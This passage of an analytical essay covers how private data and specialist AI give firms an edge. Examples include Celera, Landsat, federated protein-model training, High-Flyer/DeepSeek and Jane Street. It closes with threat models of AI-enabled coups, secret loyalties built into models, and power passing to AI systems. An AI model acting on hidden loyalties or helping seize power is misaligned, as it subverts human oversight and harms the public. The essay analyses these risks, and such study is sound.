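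The loss to science as a whole may be smaller than 20% to 30%, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes could have worked on others instead. Competition from Celera may also have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved the date to 2003 after Celera's launch. So the study measures the harm from Celera's restrictions, but it doesn't show whether the world would have been better off without Celera.

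Celera's restrictions measurably held back other people's research but did not make the company dominant. It became a modest diagnostics business, which Quest Diagnostics bought in 2011 for about $671 million.

### Why gene patents had no such effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, asked the same question about patents on human genes and got a different answer. They linked the gene sequences in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have made patents look beneficial.

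They therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so similar applications can end differently depending on who reviews them. With both methods, patents had no quantitatively important effect, on average, on later research and products.

The most likely explanation is that a patent restricts how people may use information, while Celera restricted access to the information itself. The US patent office normally publishes applications, even those it later rejects, so scientists could read the sequences in both groups that Sampat and Williams compared. A scientist can also study a patented gene without checking who owns the patent. Celera, however, required researchers to accept a contract before seeing any of its data.

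A closed AI model is more like Celera's database than like a patent. IsoDDE is even more restricted, because Celera gave academics free access. However, Celera's data on a gene had no substitute until the public project sequenced that gene, whereas chemists without IsoDDE can use open models that do part of the same job. The 20% to 30% figure therefore shows that even brief exclusivity can do harm, but it is not an estimate of the harm from closed models.

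### Satellite images and the search for gold

Making data available to everyone may most benefit established companies, which have more staff to analyze them, or newcomers, which had less data to begin with. A test of this came from Landsat, the US satellite program that took the first systematic pictures of the Earth's land from space. From 1972 anyone could buy its images for about $10 to $50 each. NASA had designed the images mainly for agriculture, but they also revealed large geological faults, along which gold often lies.

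*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) used gaps in the satellites' coverage to measure what the images were worth to gold companies. Some regions had no usable picture for years because tape recorders on the satellites wore out or clouds hid the ground. Nagaraj's 2015 draft, *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, splits most of the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each 185 kilometers across, and matches them with 740 significant gold discoveries from 1950 to 1990.

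Suppose two blocks each have a 0.1% chance of a discovery per year. One gets a clear image in 1973 and the other in 1978. If the chance rises to 0.2% in the first block between those dates but stays at 0.1% in the second, the image probably caused the increase. This method compares each block with its own past, so it doesn't matter if one contains more gold. A worldwide change, such as the soaring gold price of the 1970s, would affect both blocks, so it couldn't explain a rise in only one.

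The images nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries, and newcomers' share of them rose from about 10% to 25%. The newcomers were small exploration companies that had little or no income from mines and raised money from investors. In Nagaraj's draft, their discoveries increased 5.8-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for established companies.

If newcomers had made 10 of every 100 discoveries before, those rates would raise their count to 58 and the established companies' count from 90 to 153. Free data made the industry less concentrated because newcomers grew much faster. Established companies would still be ahead, and would have made more of the additional discoveries, 63 against 48.

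Large mining companies could already pay for aerial surveys, so they probably learned less from the satellites than small ones did. In the hedge fund study by Sheng and colleagues, by contrast, large companies gained most from ChatGPT even though anyone could use it. The results may differ because the satellites supplied the map that small exploration companies lacked, and those companies already had geologists to use it. Small hedge funds with ChatGPT still lacked the data and specialists that made it profitable.

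Newcomers also needed to be able to keep what they found. The images had almost three times as much effect in regions with secure property rights and clear mining rules as in regions without them. There, the images helped established companies but not small ones. This result is less certain than the main one because the regional ratings come from a 2014 survey, decades after the discoveries.

Nagaraj could not check which companies had bought images because, judging from his interviews, the records no longer exist. If the images caused the discoveries, they should have helped less where trees cover the rocks. The estimated effect was much smaller in heavily forested blocks, but too imprecise to be conclusive. He roughly estimated the gain at $17 million per mapped block over 15 years, or about $10 billion in gold reserves for an area the size of the United States. The program had cost about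 $125 million at launch.

### Selling early access to human data

Today's owners of biomedical data often sell exclusive access for a limited time. The DNA-testing company 23andMe did so in 2018, when the drug company GSK invested $300 million in it and became its only partner for finding new drug targets in customers' data. GSK later paid $50 million to extend the arrangement to a fifth year. After its exclusive rights ended in 2023, GSK paid $20 million for one year of non-exclusive access. The $300 million isn't directly comparable with the later payments, because it also bought shares in 23andMe.

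The partners started about 50 drug programs, but none had produced an approved medicine when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. That July, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought most of the business for $305 million, after outbidding the drug company Regeneron. The price came to roughly $20 for each of about 15 million customers, and it included the testing business as well as the data. A large private database was therefore worth surprisingly little without a reliable way to turn it into medicines.

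Unlike a drug company's protein structures, a collection of personal data can also shrink when its ownership changes, because people can ask for their data to be deleted. In June 2025 the company's interim chief executive told a congressional committee that about 1.9 million customers had done so since the bankruptcy.

UK Biobank, a charity that holds samples and health records from half a million volunteers, gives companies temporary exclusive access to new data in return for funding it. Thirteen drug companies funded measurements of nearly 3,000 proteins in the blood of about 54,000 participants. In 2023 the companies published more than 14,000 links between genetic variants and protein levels, most of them new. In January 2025 the charity announced a much larger project with 14 companies to measure up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples. The companies get about nine months of exclusive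 access before other approved researchers can use the results.

Nine months is long enough to spot a promising drug target and file a patent on a molecule that acts on it. Celera's example suggests that outsiders may not fully make up the lost time. But the public project was going to sequence Celera's genes anyway, while it's not clear who else would have paid to measure these proteins. If no one would have, outsiders lose little by waiting.

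### Training one model on several companies' secrets

Drug companies rarely sell access to the protein structures they determine in their own laboratories. A structure may reveal which protein a company is targeting and which molecules it is trying. Isomorphic has sought such structures. Its director of machine learning, Michael Schaarschmidt, told Scientific American that the company trains on public and synthetic data and tries to license other sources.

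These structures are valuable because few public ones include a druglike molecule. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* quotes an estimate of about 2% for the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3. The estimate comes from Robin Röhm, chief executive of Apheris, a Berlin company that helps drug companies train models together. The main public archive holds roughly 240,000 structures, so 2% would be about 5,000. A single large drug company may have as many in its own files.

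Federated training lets several companies train one model without showing one another their data. In the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, companies began with OpenFold3, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that anyone may use commercially. Each company trained a copy on its own computers, using about 4,000 to 8,000 of its own structures. It then sent the copy's weights, the numbers that determine the model's predictions, to Apheris, which combined all the copies into one model and returned it to every company for another round.

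Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. A company with 8,000 structures changes it to 0.56, and a company with 4,000 changes it to 0.47. The simplest way to combine them is an average in proportion to the amount of data:

(8,000 × 0.56 + 4,000 × 0.47) / 12,000 = 0.53

Apheris repeats this kind of step for the whole model, which has hundreds of millions of weights, so nobody can read a structure directly from the result. Members' secrets could still leak. Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist at Vanderbilt University, told Science News that AlphaFold 2 partly memorizes structures it has seen. If the joint model did the same, a member might notice unusually accurate predictions for an obscure protein and guess that a rival was working on it.

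AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson founded the initiative, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined later, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). The five companies have since finished training on more than 20,000 private structures. Apheris reports that the model also became significantly better at predicting how proteins fit together, although this was not the aim of the training.

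Apheris' *Advancing protein prediction with Federated Learning on NVIDIA DGX Cloud* reports that federated training can match the results of training on all the data in one place. Apheris sells this service, so independent tests would be more convincing.

The arrangement spreads the advantage among its members and, for now, largely limits it to them. Under the contracts Apheris describes, the members own the finished model's weights. Companies that would otherwise hoard their data get part of the benefit of a merger while remaining competitors.

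To join, a company needs a large collection of private structures, which a new company is unlikely to have. This is almost the reverse of Landsat, where newcomers could buy the same images as everyone else. A federation of established companies will probably narrow the gaps between its members and widen the gap between them and small companies outside. Johnson & Johnson is especially well placed because it is also one of Isomorphic's partners.

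Apheris now sells software called Foundry, which it says gives customers capabilities from its federated networks. If those capabilities include models trained on members' data, a small company could benefit from the federation without contributing to it. But Apheris would presumably need the members' permission, and the members have little reason to let competitors use their best model. Four companies have already founded a follow-on project to train a shared model of how drugs bind.

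### How much private data matter

How much outsiders lose depends on how much the private structures improve a model, and experts disagree about that. Diego del Alamo suspects that private data might explain some of IsoDDE's performance. He works at Takeda, which has its own structures and belongs to the federation. Gabriele Corso of Boltz thinks public data still allow "a lot of improvements," and told Scientific American that IsoDDE's scores were a baseline "to match — but also to pass." Each man's employer would benefit if he is right.

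A rival company has since passed those scores by a small margin. *RUBY* (Genesis Research Team, 2026) describes a model, trained on public and private measurements, that predicts how strongly a molecule acts on a protein. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured strength, where 1 is perfect. Boltz-2's public scores are those its developers reported.

| Test | RUBY | IsoDDE | Boltz-2 | RUBY's lead over Boltz-2 |
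|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFE (public) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| CASP16 (public) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| FEP+4 (public) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Drug projects at Genesis and its partner Incyte (private) | 0.59 | – | 0.45 | 0.14 |

All the models with private results did worse on real drug projects than on the public tests. This supports Apheris's claim that public models lose accuracy on the unfamiliar molecules that drug companies work with. But RUBY's score also fell, and its lead over Boltz-2 was no larger on the private projects than on the public tests as a group. If private data were the main reason for RUBY's success, one might expect a larger lead on the private projects. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because Genesis's private training data may have had little to do with those projects.

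*RUBY* also offers some support for Corso's position. Genesis assembled 5.41 million usable measurements from public sources, nearly four times as many as the developers of AQAffinity, an open competitor, had released. It removed or withheld 8.4% of the measurements it had first collected. In one case, two public databases had assigned 885 molecules to the wrong protein because its name was similar to that of the correct one. Anyone could have corrected that mistake without secret laboratory results. Genesis has now released the cleaned data for academic and commercial use.

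Methods matter too, and some are never published. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that AlphaFold 3 was hard to reproduce partly because its developers had not written down every technical setting. A model can therefore stay ahead even if competing developers have the same data. Sherman also cautioned against expecting OpenFold3 to change drug discovery dramatically, and called it a starting point.

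The federation's members could help settle the dispute by testing their versions of OpenFold3 from before and after the private training on new structures that neither version was trained on. The difference in accuracy would show how much the 20,000 private structures helped. For now, better use of public data seems enough to close much of the gap on public tests. Private data probably help most with proteins and molecules unlike anything in the public archive, which are often the ones drug companies care about.

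### New data for everyone

Another way to weaken a private advantage is to produce similar data and give them away. In June 2025, the UK government announced OpenBind, a project to do this for drug design. Scientists soak protein crystals in candidate molecules, use powerful X-rays to see where the molecules attach, and measure how strongly they bind. According to an October 2025 announcement on Business Wire, OpenBind would use its results to improve OpenFold3.

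OpenBind made its first release in the summer of 2026. It consists of 717 new structures of proteins with molecules bound to them and a fully open co-folding model, OpenBind-0 (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The 717 structures are less than 4% of the number the five drug companies used, and a tiny part of the project's long-term goal of about half a million. If OpenBind gets near that goal, its collection would be much larger than the federation's.

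The release is already useful as a test because developers had not seen the structures. On 494 OpenBind compounds, *RUBY* reports a rank correlation of 0.57 for its own model, 0.54 for one from Apheris and 0.51 for Nesso-1, an open model. These scores are closer together than those on some older tests, and all leave a lot of room for improvement.

The UK government also owns a stake in Isomorphic, so it stands to gain from the company's lead while paying for data that could help others catch up.

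The European Union's European Health Data Space, which became law in March 2025, will require hospitals, companies and other holders of health data to make them available for approved purposes, including research and training AI systems. Researchers will apply to a national authority for a permit and analyze the data on a secure computer system, but will not be able to download individual records. Users will have to publish their results, and patients will be able to opt out.

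Most of these rules don't apply until March 2029, and those for genetic data start in March 2031. Until then, researchers depend largely on existing national systems and private agreements. The law also protects trade secrets, and an authority can refuse access if it can't adequately protect them. How much companies will have to share may depend on how often authorities refuse access for this reason.

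A small company could eventually study health records that only a large one can afford to collect today. But the law covers data about people's health, not the structures that chemists determine in a drug company's laboratory, so even when it applies in full, it won't give anyone else access to the federation's 20,000 structures.

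## What owners have done with the profits

A trading firm that has reached its capacity limit has to find another use for its profit. Some owners have put theirs into general AI, elections or science. We can often find out how much they spent, but it is harder to tell what they got for it.

### From a hedge fund to DeepSeek

The best-known example of an owner turning its profits into general AI is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund company founded in 2015 that uses AI to predict markets. It was the first Chinese quantitative fund to raise more than 100 billion yuan (around $15 billion), according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. Caproasia, a finance news site, reports that High-Flyer spent 200 million yuan on its first AI computing cluster and 1 billion yuan on its second. If the company charged its clients 1% a year, one year's fees on 100 billion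 yuan would have paid for the second cluster.

In 2023 High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned its deep-learning research branch into DeepSeek, which builds general language models. The Edge Singapore reports that High-Flyer funded the work from its research budget and that DeepSeek used the fund's computers. These included 10,000 Nvidia graphics processors that High-Flyer had acquired by 2021, before the United States banned the export of such chips to China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several math and coding tests, and US technology shares fell sharply within days.

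Liang could make this bet without persuading anyone else. The journalist Eduardo Baptista reports that Liang owns 55% of High-Flyer and holds 99% of its voting rights, but that it is unclear how much the firm has invested in DeepSeek. High-Flyer's money gave Liang control of a leading AI developer, but he does not have exclusive use of DeepSeek's main models, because anyone can download them.

Liang may have planned his move into general AI before High-Flyer ran into trouble, rather than because his trading models had run out of room. He began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025). That same year, High-Flyer apologized to investors for record losses and stopped accepting new money, and its assets later fell to about 60 billion yuan. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023), an interview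 from the year DeepSeek started, Liang said the company made the move because it wanted to and was able to.

The trading business has since recovered. FX Leaders' *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025* reports that High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% that year and estimates that they could have earned more than $700 million in fees. If the estimate is roughly right, High-Flyer could pay for several clusters like its second one every year.

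### Jane Street's stakes in AI companies

Jane Street bought shares in AI companies instead of starting one. In 2024 it was among the buyers when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that private investments added about $830 million to Jane Street's trading revenue in the third quarter of 2025, the vast majority of it from Anthropic.

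Jane Street has not published the size of its stake in Anthropic, but it can be roughly estimated from the $830 million gain. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September. About $13 billion of the increase was new money from investors, so each existing share became worth about 2.8 times as much. If the whole gain came from this rise, Jane Street's shares rose in value from about $470 million to $1.3 billion, or 0.7% of Anthropic. The stake could be larger or smaller, because Jane Street may have recorded part of the rise in another quarter or traded some of the shares.

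Google's stake in Anthropic gives it little or no control. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held about 14% of the company, under a contract that caps its share at 15%, and had no voting rights or board seat. A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors.

In November 2024, Jane Street also helped lead a $650 million purchase of shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The money went to existing shareholders, not to CoreWeave, and CoreWeave's founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each. As far as outsiders can tell, Jane Street's AI stakes have given it a share of other companies' profits and part of the risk that contributed to its July 2026 loss.

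### Donations on both sides

Under American law, a person can give no more than a few thousand dollars per election directly to a candidate for Congress or president. But since 2010, political groups called super PACs have been able to accept unlimited sums and spend them on advertising, as long as they don't coordinate it with the candidate. They have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

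In 2016 the two most prominent donors from quantitative trading both came from Renaissance Technologies. Jim Simons, its founder, gave more than $20 million, nearly all of it to Democrats. Robert Mercer, then its co-chief executive, gave more than $20 million to Republicans. Profits from the firm's Medallion fund therefore helped pay for both campaigns.

The largest recent donors have been Republicans. Ken Griffin of Citadel Securities gave more than $100 million in the 2024 elections. Jeff Yass, co-founder of the trading firm Susquehanna International Group, also gave more than $100 million that year, according to The New York Times' *4 Takeaways on How Billionaires Are Donating to Federal Elections*. Simons died in May 2024, and no other owner of a quantitative trading firm has given Democrats as much as Yass and Griffin have given Republicans.

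Yass gave more for the 2026 midterms than he had for the 2024 elections. His federal donations had reached $110.4 million by 14 October (Zdun and Schleifer, *Megadonantes de las Midterms 2026*, 2026). Common Dreams reported earlier in the campaign that at least $16 million had gone to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. In the fall he gave another $10 million to a group supporting Vivek Ramaswamy for governor of Ohio (Political Wire, *Three Megadonors Are Powering the GOP Spending Edge*, 2026).

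In *$1.4 billion in dark money*, Legum (2026) calculates from federal filings that candidates, parties and outside groups had spent about $13.4 billion on the midterms by mid-October. Yass's donations equal 0.8% of that. Known donation totals are minimums, because $1.4 billion came from nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. Trading-firm owners, or anyone else, could have given some of that money.

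### Did the money change anything?

The candidate who spends more wins over 90% of U.S. House races, according to research that Fortune (2026) cites. The spending may not have won those races, because donors prefer to back likely winners, and a popular incumbent can raise a lot of money against an opponent who never had a chance. The economist Steven Levitt tried to remove this problem in 1994 by studying elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that spending had an extremely small effect on the result.

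Griffin's record in Illinois shows that political spending does not reliably get donors what they want. In 2020 he gave about $54 million to defeat a constitutional amendment that would have let the state tax high incomes at higher rates. Governor J. B. Pritzker, a billionaire whose family owns much of the Hyatt hotel chain, spent slightly more to support it. The amendment failed. Two years later Griffin gave $50 million to a candidate for governor, who finished third in the Republican primary.

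Yass is more likely to have helped change a law. He has for years supported using public money to pay for private schooling. In November 2023, 21 Republicans in the Texas House joined Democrats to block a plan to do this. A month later Yass gave $6 million to Governor Greg Abbott, who then campaigned against many of those 21 in their primaries. Most of them had left the House by 2025, when it passed a $1 billion program with only two Republicans opposed. Yass's money probably helped, but the plan might have passed without it, because Abbott already had a large campaign fund and other donors, and Trump endorsed several of the challengers.

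Yass's interest in TikTok has drawn more suspicion. Susquehanna owns roughly 15% of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created it. In March 2024, shortly after meeting Yass, Trump came out against a bill that would force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Trump denied discussing TikTok with him. Congress passed the bill anyway, but Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement as president. Yass had a motive and the timing looks bad, but Trump also had reasons of his own, since he had become popular on TikTok during his campaign.

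Besides paying for advertising, Mercer tried to buy better tools for persuasion. He put at least $10 million into the news site Breitbart and at least $5 million into Cambridge Analytica, a consulting company that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission, and it boasted that it could tailor messages to their personalities. After a long investigation, Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software. There is little evidence that Cambridge Analytica had any unusual ability, even though Mercer had helped to run the world's most successful forecasting firm.

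None of these cases has a proper comparison, such as a similar state where the donor stayed out, but they do show that owners can afford to keep trying. A donor who earns $1 billion a year can spend $50 million on a losing candidate and have as much to spend the next year.

### India's case against Jane Street

India has taken the most serious government action against one of these firms. On 3 July 2025 its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), barred four Jane Street companies from trading and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, then worth about $570 million. It accused them of manipulating share indexes to profit from options, contracts whose payout depends on the index's level on a set day.

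The scheme SEBI alleges depended on a small market setting prices for a much larger one. According to SEBI's order, attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), turnover in options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, was 353 times the turnover in the shares themselves on 17 January 2024. That morning, SEBI says, Jane Street bought the bank shares and related futures so aggressively that the index rose. This lowered the price of options that pay out when the index falls, which Jane Street bought, and raised the price of options that pay out when it rises, which Jane Street sold. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped.

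SEBI identified 15 days on which Jane Street traded this way. On those days the firm lost 2 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 39 billion on the options. On six other days, according to SEBI, it traded heavily near the close to move the level at which the options paid out. Three of those days were in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm in writing.

Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the tribunal hearing its appeal that the bank shares had sometimes risen while the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*). The firm also argues that the exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department had already reviewed its trades and found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). SEBI's timeline of the case lists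 the exchange's November 2024 report but not its conclusion.

In 2025 Jane Street told its staff that the trades were ordinary arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. If options imply a higher price for the index than the shares do, a trader can buy the shares, sell the index through options and profit when the two prices meet. That would explain why Jane Street traded both at once, but it doesn't easily explain the sizes of the positions. The two sides of an arbitrage are normally about equal, and SEBI calculated that on 17 January the options position was about seven times as large as the position in shares and futures.

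Nobody has yet ruled on whether Jane Street broke the law. The 2025 order is provisional, and SEBI says it is still investigating. Jane Street's current appeal concerns which documents SEBI must hand over, such as records that identify the other side of each trade. SEBI's lawyer called the requests "absurd" and said the firm had still not replied to the order, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). The tribunal finished hearing arguments on 21 October 2026 and reserved its decision (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). SEBI lifted the trading ban after Jane Street deposited the money, but as of early October the firm had not resumed trading in India.

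The case shows that a government can shut such a firm out of its market overnight. For Jane Street this was costly but bearable. It had made $4.3 billion in India from January 2023 to March 2025, or about $1.9 billion a year, which is roughly 5% of its worldwide trading revenue in 2025. The impounded sum was about an eighth of the $4.3 billion.

SEBI found the trades partly because of a lawsuit Jane Street had brought to protect a secret strategy. In April 2024 the firm was suing Millennium Management, a hedge fund company, and two former employees for allegedly stealing the valuable strategy. Press reports revealed that it involved Indian options, and SEBI began looking into the firm's trades that month.

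If SEBI's account is right, some of the profit came from having enough money to move a market rather than from predicting it better. A firm may not need an exceptional model to move a market. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two little-known Indian companies over a similar pattern of trades in smaller shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

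### Taxes and gifts

Governments take a large part of these profits through ordinary taxation. XTX's tax bill for 2025 was £580 million. In the United States, the bill depends heavily on how a firm describes its trading. The government taxes profit on investments held for more than a year at a lower rate, and Medallion's trades are far too short to qualify. For years it traded through contracts with banks, under which the banks owned the shares and Renaissance decided what to buy and sell. Medallion kept each contract for more than a year and claimed the lower rate on the profit. At the rates in force for much of that time, investors would have owed $150 million instead of $350 million in tax on $1 billion of profit.

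The tax authorities rejected this arrangement. In 2021 current and former Renaissance executives, including Simons and Mercer, agreed to pay as much as $7 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. Mercer had been one of Trump's most important supporters, but the dispute continued throughout Trump's first term, and Mercer's donations did not eliminate the bill.

Simons gave billions of dollars to science and education. His foundation runs the Flatiron Institute in New York, where scientists write software for fields such as astronomy and biology and release much of it for free. In 2023 the foundation gave $500 million to Stony Brook University, where Simons once led the mathematics department. Griffin has given more than $500 million to Harvard. Caproasia lists 221 million yuan in donations connected with High-Flyer in 2022, of which one employee gave 138 million.

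Some of this giving creates new specialist tools. David Shaw, founder of the trading firm D. E. Shaw, used part of his fortune to set up a research company that designs the Anton supercomputers, which simulate how proteins move. The company lets academic scientists use one for free but keeps others for its own work, including drug discovery. XTX Markets funds a $10 million prize for AI systems that can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Developers must make their systems public to win, though XTX keeps its own forecasting models private.

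Gifts like these spread the benefits of a secret tool to people who will never use it. They also let the donor choose which universities and sciences get the money. In the United States, taxpayers cover part of the cost, because donors can deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income.

### Are these fortunes any different?

People who made their money in other ways spend it on much the same things. This table lists the donations that Zdun and Schleifer report for the 2026 midterms. Yass is the only donor in it who became rich through quantitative trading.

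| Donor | Main source of wealth | Federal donations to 14 October 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Electric cars, rockets | 445.6 |
| Richard Uihlein | Packaging supplies | 150.0 |
| Jeff Yass | Quantitative trading, ByteDance shares | 110.4 |
| George Soros | Hedge fund run mainly on human judgment | 103.4 |
| Michael Bloomberg | Financial data terminals | 84.8 |
| Miriam Adelson | Casinos | 67.6 |
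| Paul Singer | Hedge fund that pressures companies to change | 53.6 |

MAGA Inc.'s largest donors include Yass, the pipeline billionaire Kelcy Warren, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, according to CBS News. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) finds that since 2010 the 40 largest donors in midterm elections have come to give more, favor Republicans more and disclose less. Trading profits are at most a small part of that change, and the main newcomers are cryptocurrency companies.

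A trading firm has one political advantage over a carmaker, which is that the public can't boycott it. When Musk's politics angered people in 2025, some of them stopped buying Teslas. Medallion has no customers, and it trades on exchanges where the other side doesn't know who it is dealing with.

Even a very small staff can constrain an owner, because its members are hard to replace. A few dozen unhappy scientists could do more damage to Renaissance than the same number of factory workers could do to Tesla. Mercer stepped down as Renaissance's co-chief executive in 2017 after his politics upset colleagues and some investors in the firm's outside funds.

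Trading firms are not the only companies that have grown quickly. High-Flyer reached 100 billion yuan in six years, while the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reached a stock market value of about $86 billion nine years after its founding, and it gave $55.3 million for the 2026 midterms. Secrecy makes it harder for regulators and the public to learn how a trading firm earns its money, but it doesn't hide a donation to a super PAC. A trading firm can use a nonprofit to conceal its political spending, but an oil company can do so just as easily.

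A firm with specialist AI already has much of what it needs to build general AI, and this is its most distinctive advantage. High-Flyer had thousands of suitable chips and a team that knew how to train large models. Liang's rivals in China could raise the same amount of money in 2023 but could no longer legally import the same chips. XTX's 25,000 graphics processors could also train a general model, though XTX has given no sign of wanting to build one.

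That head start matters less to someone who only wants a share in general AI, because shares cost the same whatever the buyer's business is. Google bought its stake in Anthropic mainly with profits from advertising, and Amazon bought a stake of at least similar size with profits from online shopping and cloud computing. Google's stake is about 20 times as large as Jane Street's estimated 0.7%.

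## Would specialists concentrate power as much as general AI?

The owners of trading models have bought political advertising and small stakes in AI companies, but they still depend on millions of people outside their companies to generate electricity, enforce contracts and police the streets. The main argument that general AI would concentrate power more is that it could end this dependence, for governments as well as owners. A single specialist can't do that, but a large enough collection of them might. A general model can also do specialist work that its developer keeps secret, so the difference between specialists and general AI is smaller than this argument suggests.

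### Why rulers and owners need other people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. People influence both deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott, and indirectly, by being useful. Companies have to pay workers, who then spend the money on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to run schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this indirect influence may matter even more than elections.

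Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. If AI could do nearly all mental work better than people can, they would have far fewer jobs to move into. Workers have received about 60% of US output as pay for over a century. If that share fell toward zero, most people would lose their income and their influence over what companies produce.

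By this reasoning, a trading model is like a power loom because it replaces workers in one occupation. XTX Markets may have put some human traders out of work, but those traders can look for other jobs, and the British government still needs everyone else's taxes.

General AI could reduce people's influence even if nobody kept it secret. If every company could download an excellent general model for free, no single owner would dominate, but employers would still need workers less. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that power could pass to the AI systems, because people couldn't follow decisions made at the speed and scale of AI. Open access would therefore do more to remedy the concentration that specialists cause than the loss of influence that general AI might cause.

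*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Millions of newly unemployed voters might well interrupt that progress, for example by electing a government that taxes or restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how quickly people lose their jobs, since they have to act while governments still need them.

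### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply a similar argument to a sudden seizure of power. A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991 and failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If those troops had been AI-controlled robots, the plotters would have needed only access to the system that controlled them.

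Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of state could make AI soldiers and officials loyal to one person instead of the law. They also worry that a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that a government later uses in its army, or that a small group could have sole access to AI that is better than any rival's at designing weapons, breaking into computers or planning strategy.

Specialist AI could allow someone to take over a country. A few military and hacking systems might be enough to defeat the people who would resist, and whoever used them wouldn't need to automate the rest of the economy.

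Keeping power is harder than seizing it. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and the elected government fled, but workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. Better weapons would not have helped the rebels run the railways or pay pensions. A regime with only military specialist AI would face the same problem, while one with general AI could replace the civil servants too. It would still need robots to run the railways, because general AI alone does only intellectual work.

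### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare general AI to oil. Countries that depend on oil or minerals often neglect their people, because the government's revenue comes from those resources and better schools wouldn't increase it. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have equally little reason to invest in people.

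Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they feel threatened. Politics can therefore change the outcome, though rulers would have less reason to share if AI also made it easier to put down a revolt.

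Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. No specialist supplies a share close to oil's in either country. XTX paid about 0.7% of UK corporation tax in 2025. If that tax supplies 11.5% of British revenue, XTX supplies about 0.08% of the total, and it would take about 370 such firms to match oil's share in Norway.

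### AI that speeds up its own development

A lead in general AI might also grow. Suppose one developer is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. Its rival gets the same boost six months later. By then, the leader has done as much research as it used to do in 12 months. The rival is still six months behind in time, but the gap in capability has doubled. If each new generation of AI doubled the speed of research again, the gap would keep doubling while the rival stayed six months behind.

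This example assumes that the developers have enough chips and electricity, that new ideas don't get harder to find, and that the rival can't save time by copying. It also assumes that AI speeds up the whole research process. AlphaChip can help improve the chips it runs on, but it handles only one stage of their design, so its effect on the feedback loop is limited.

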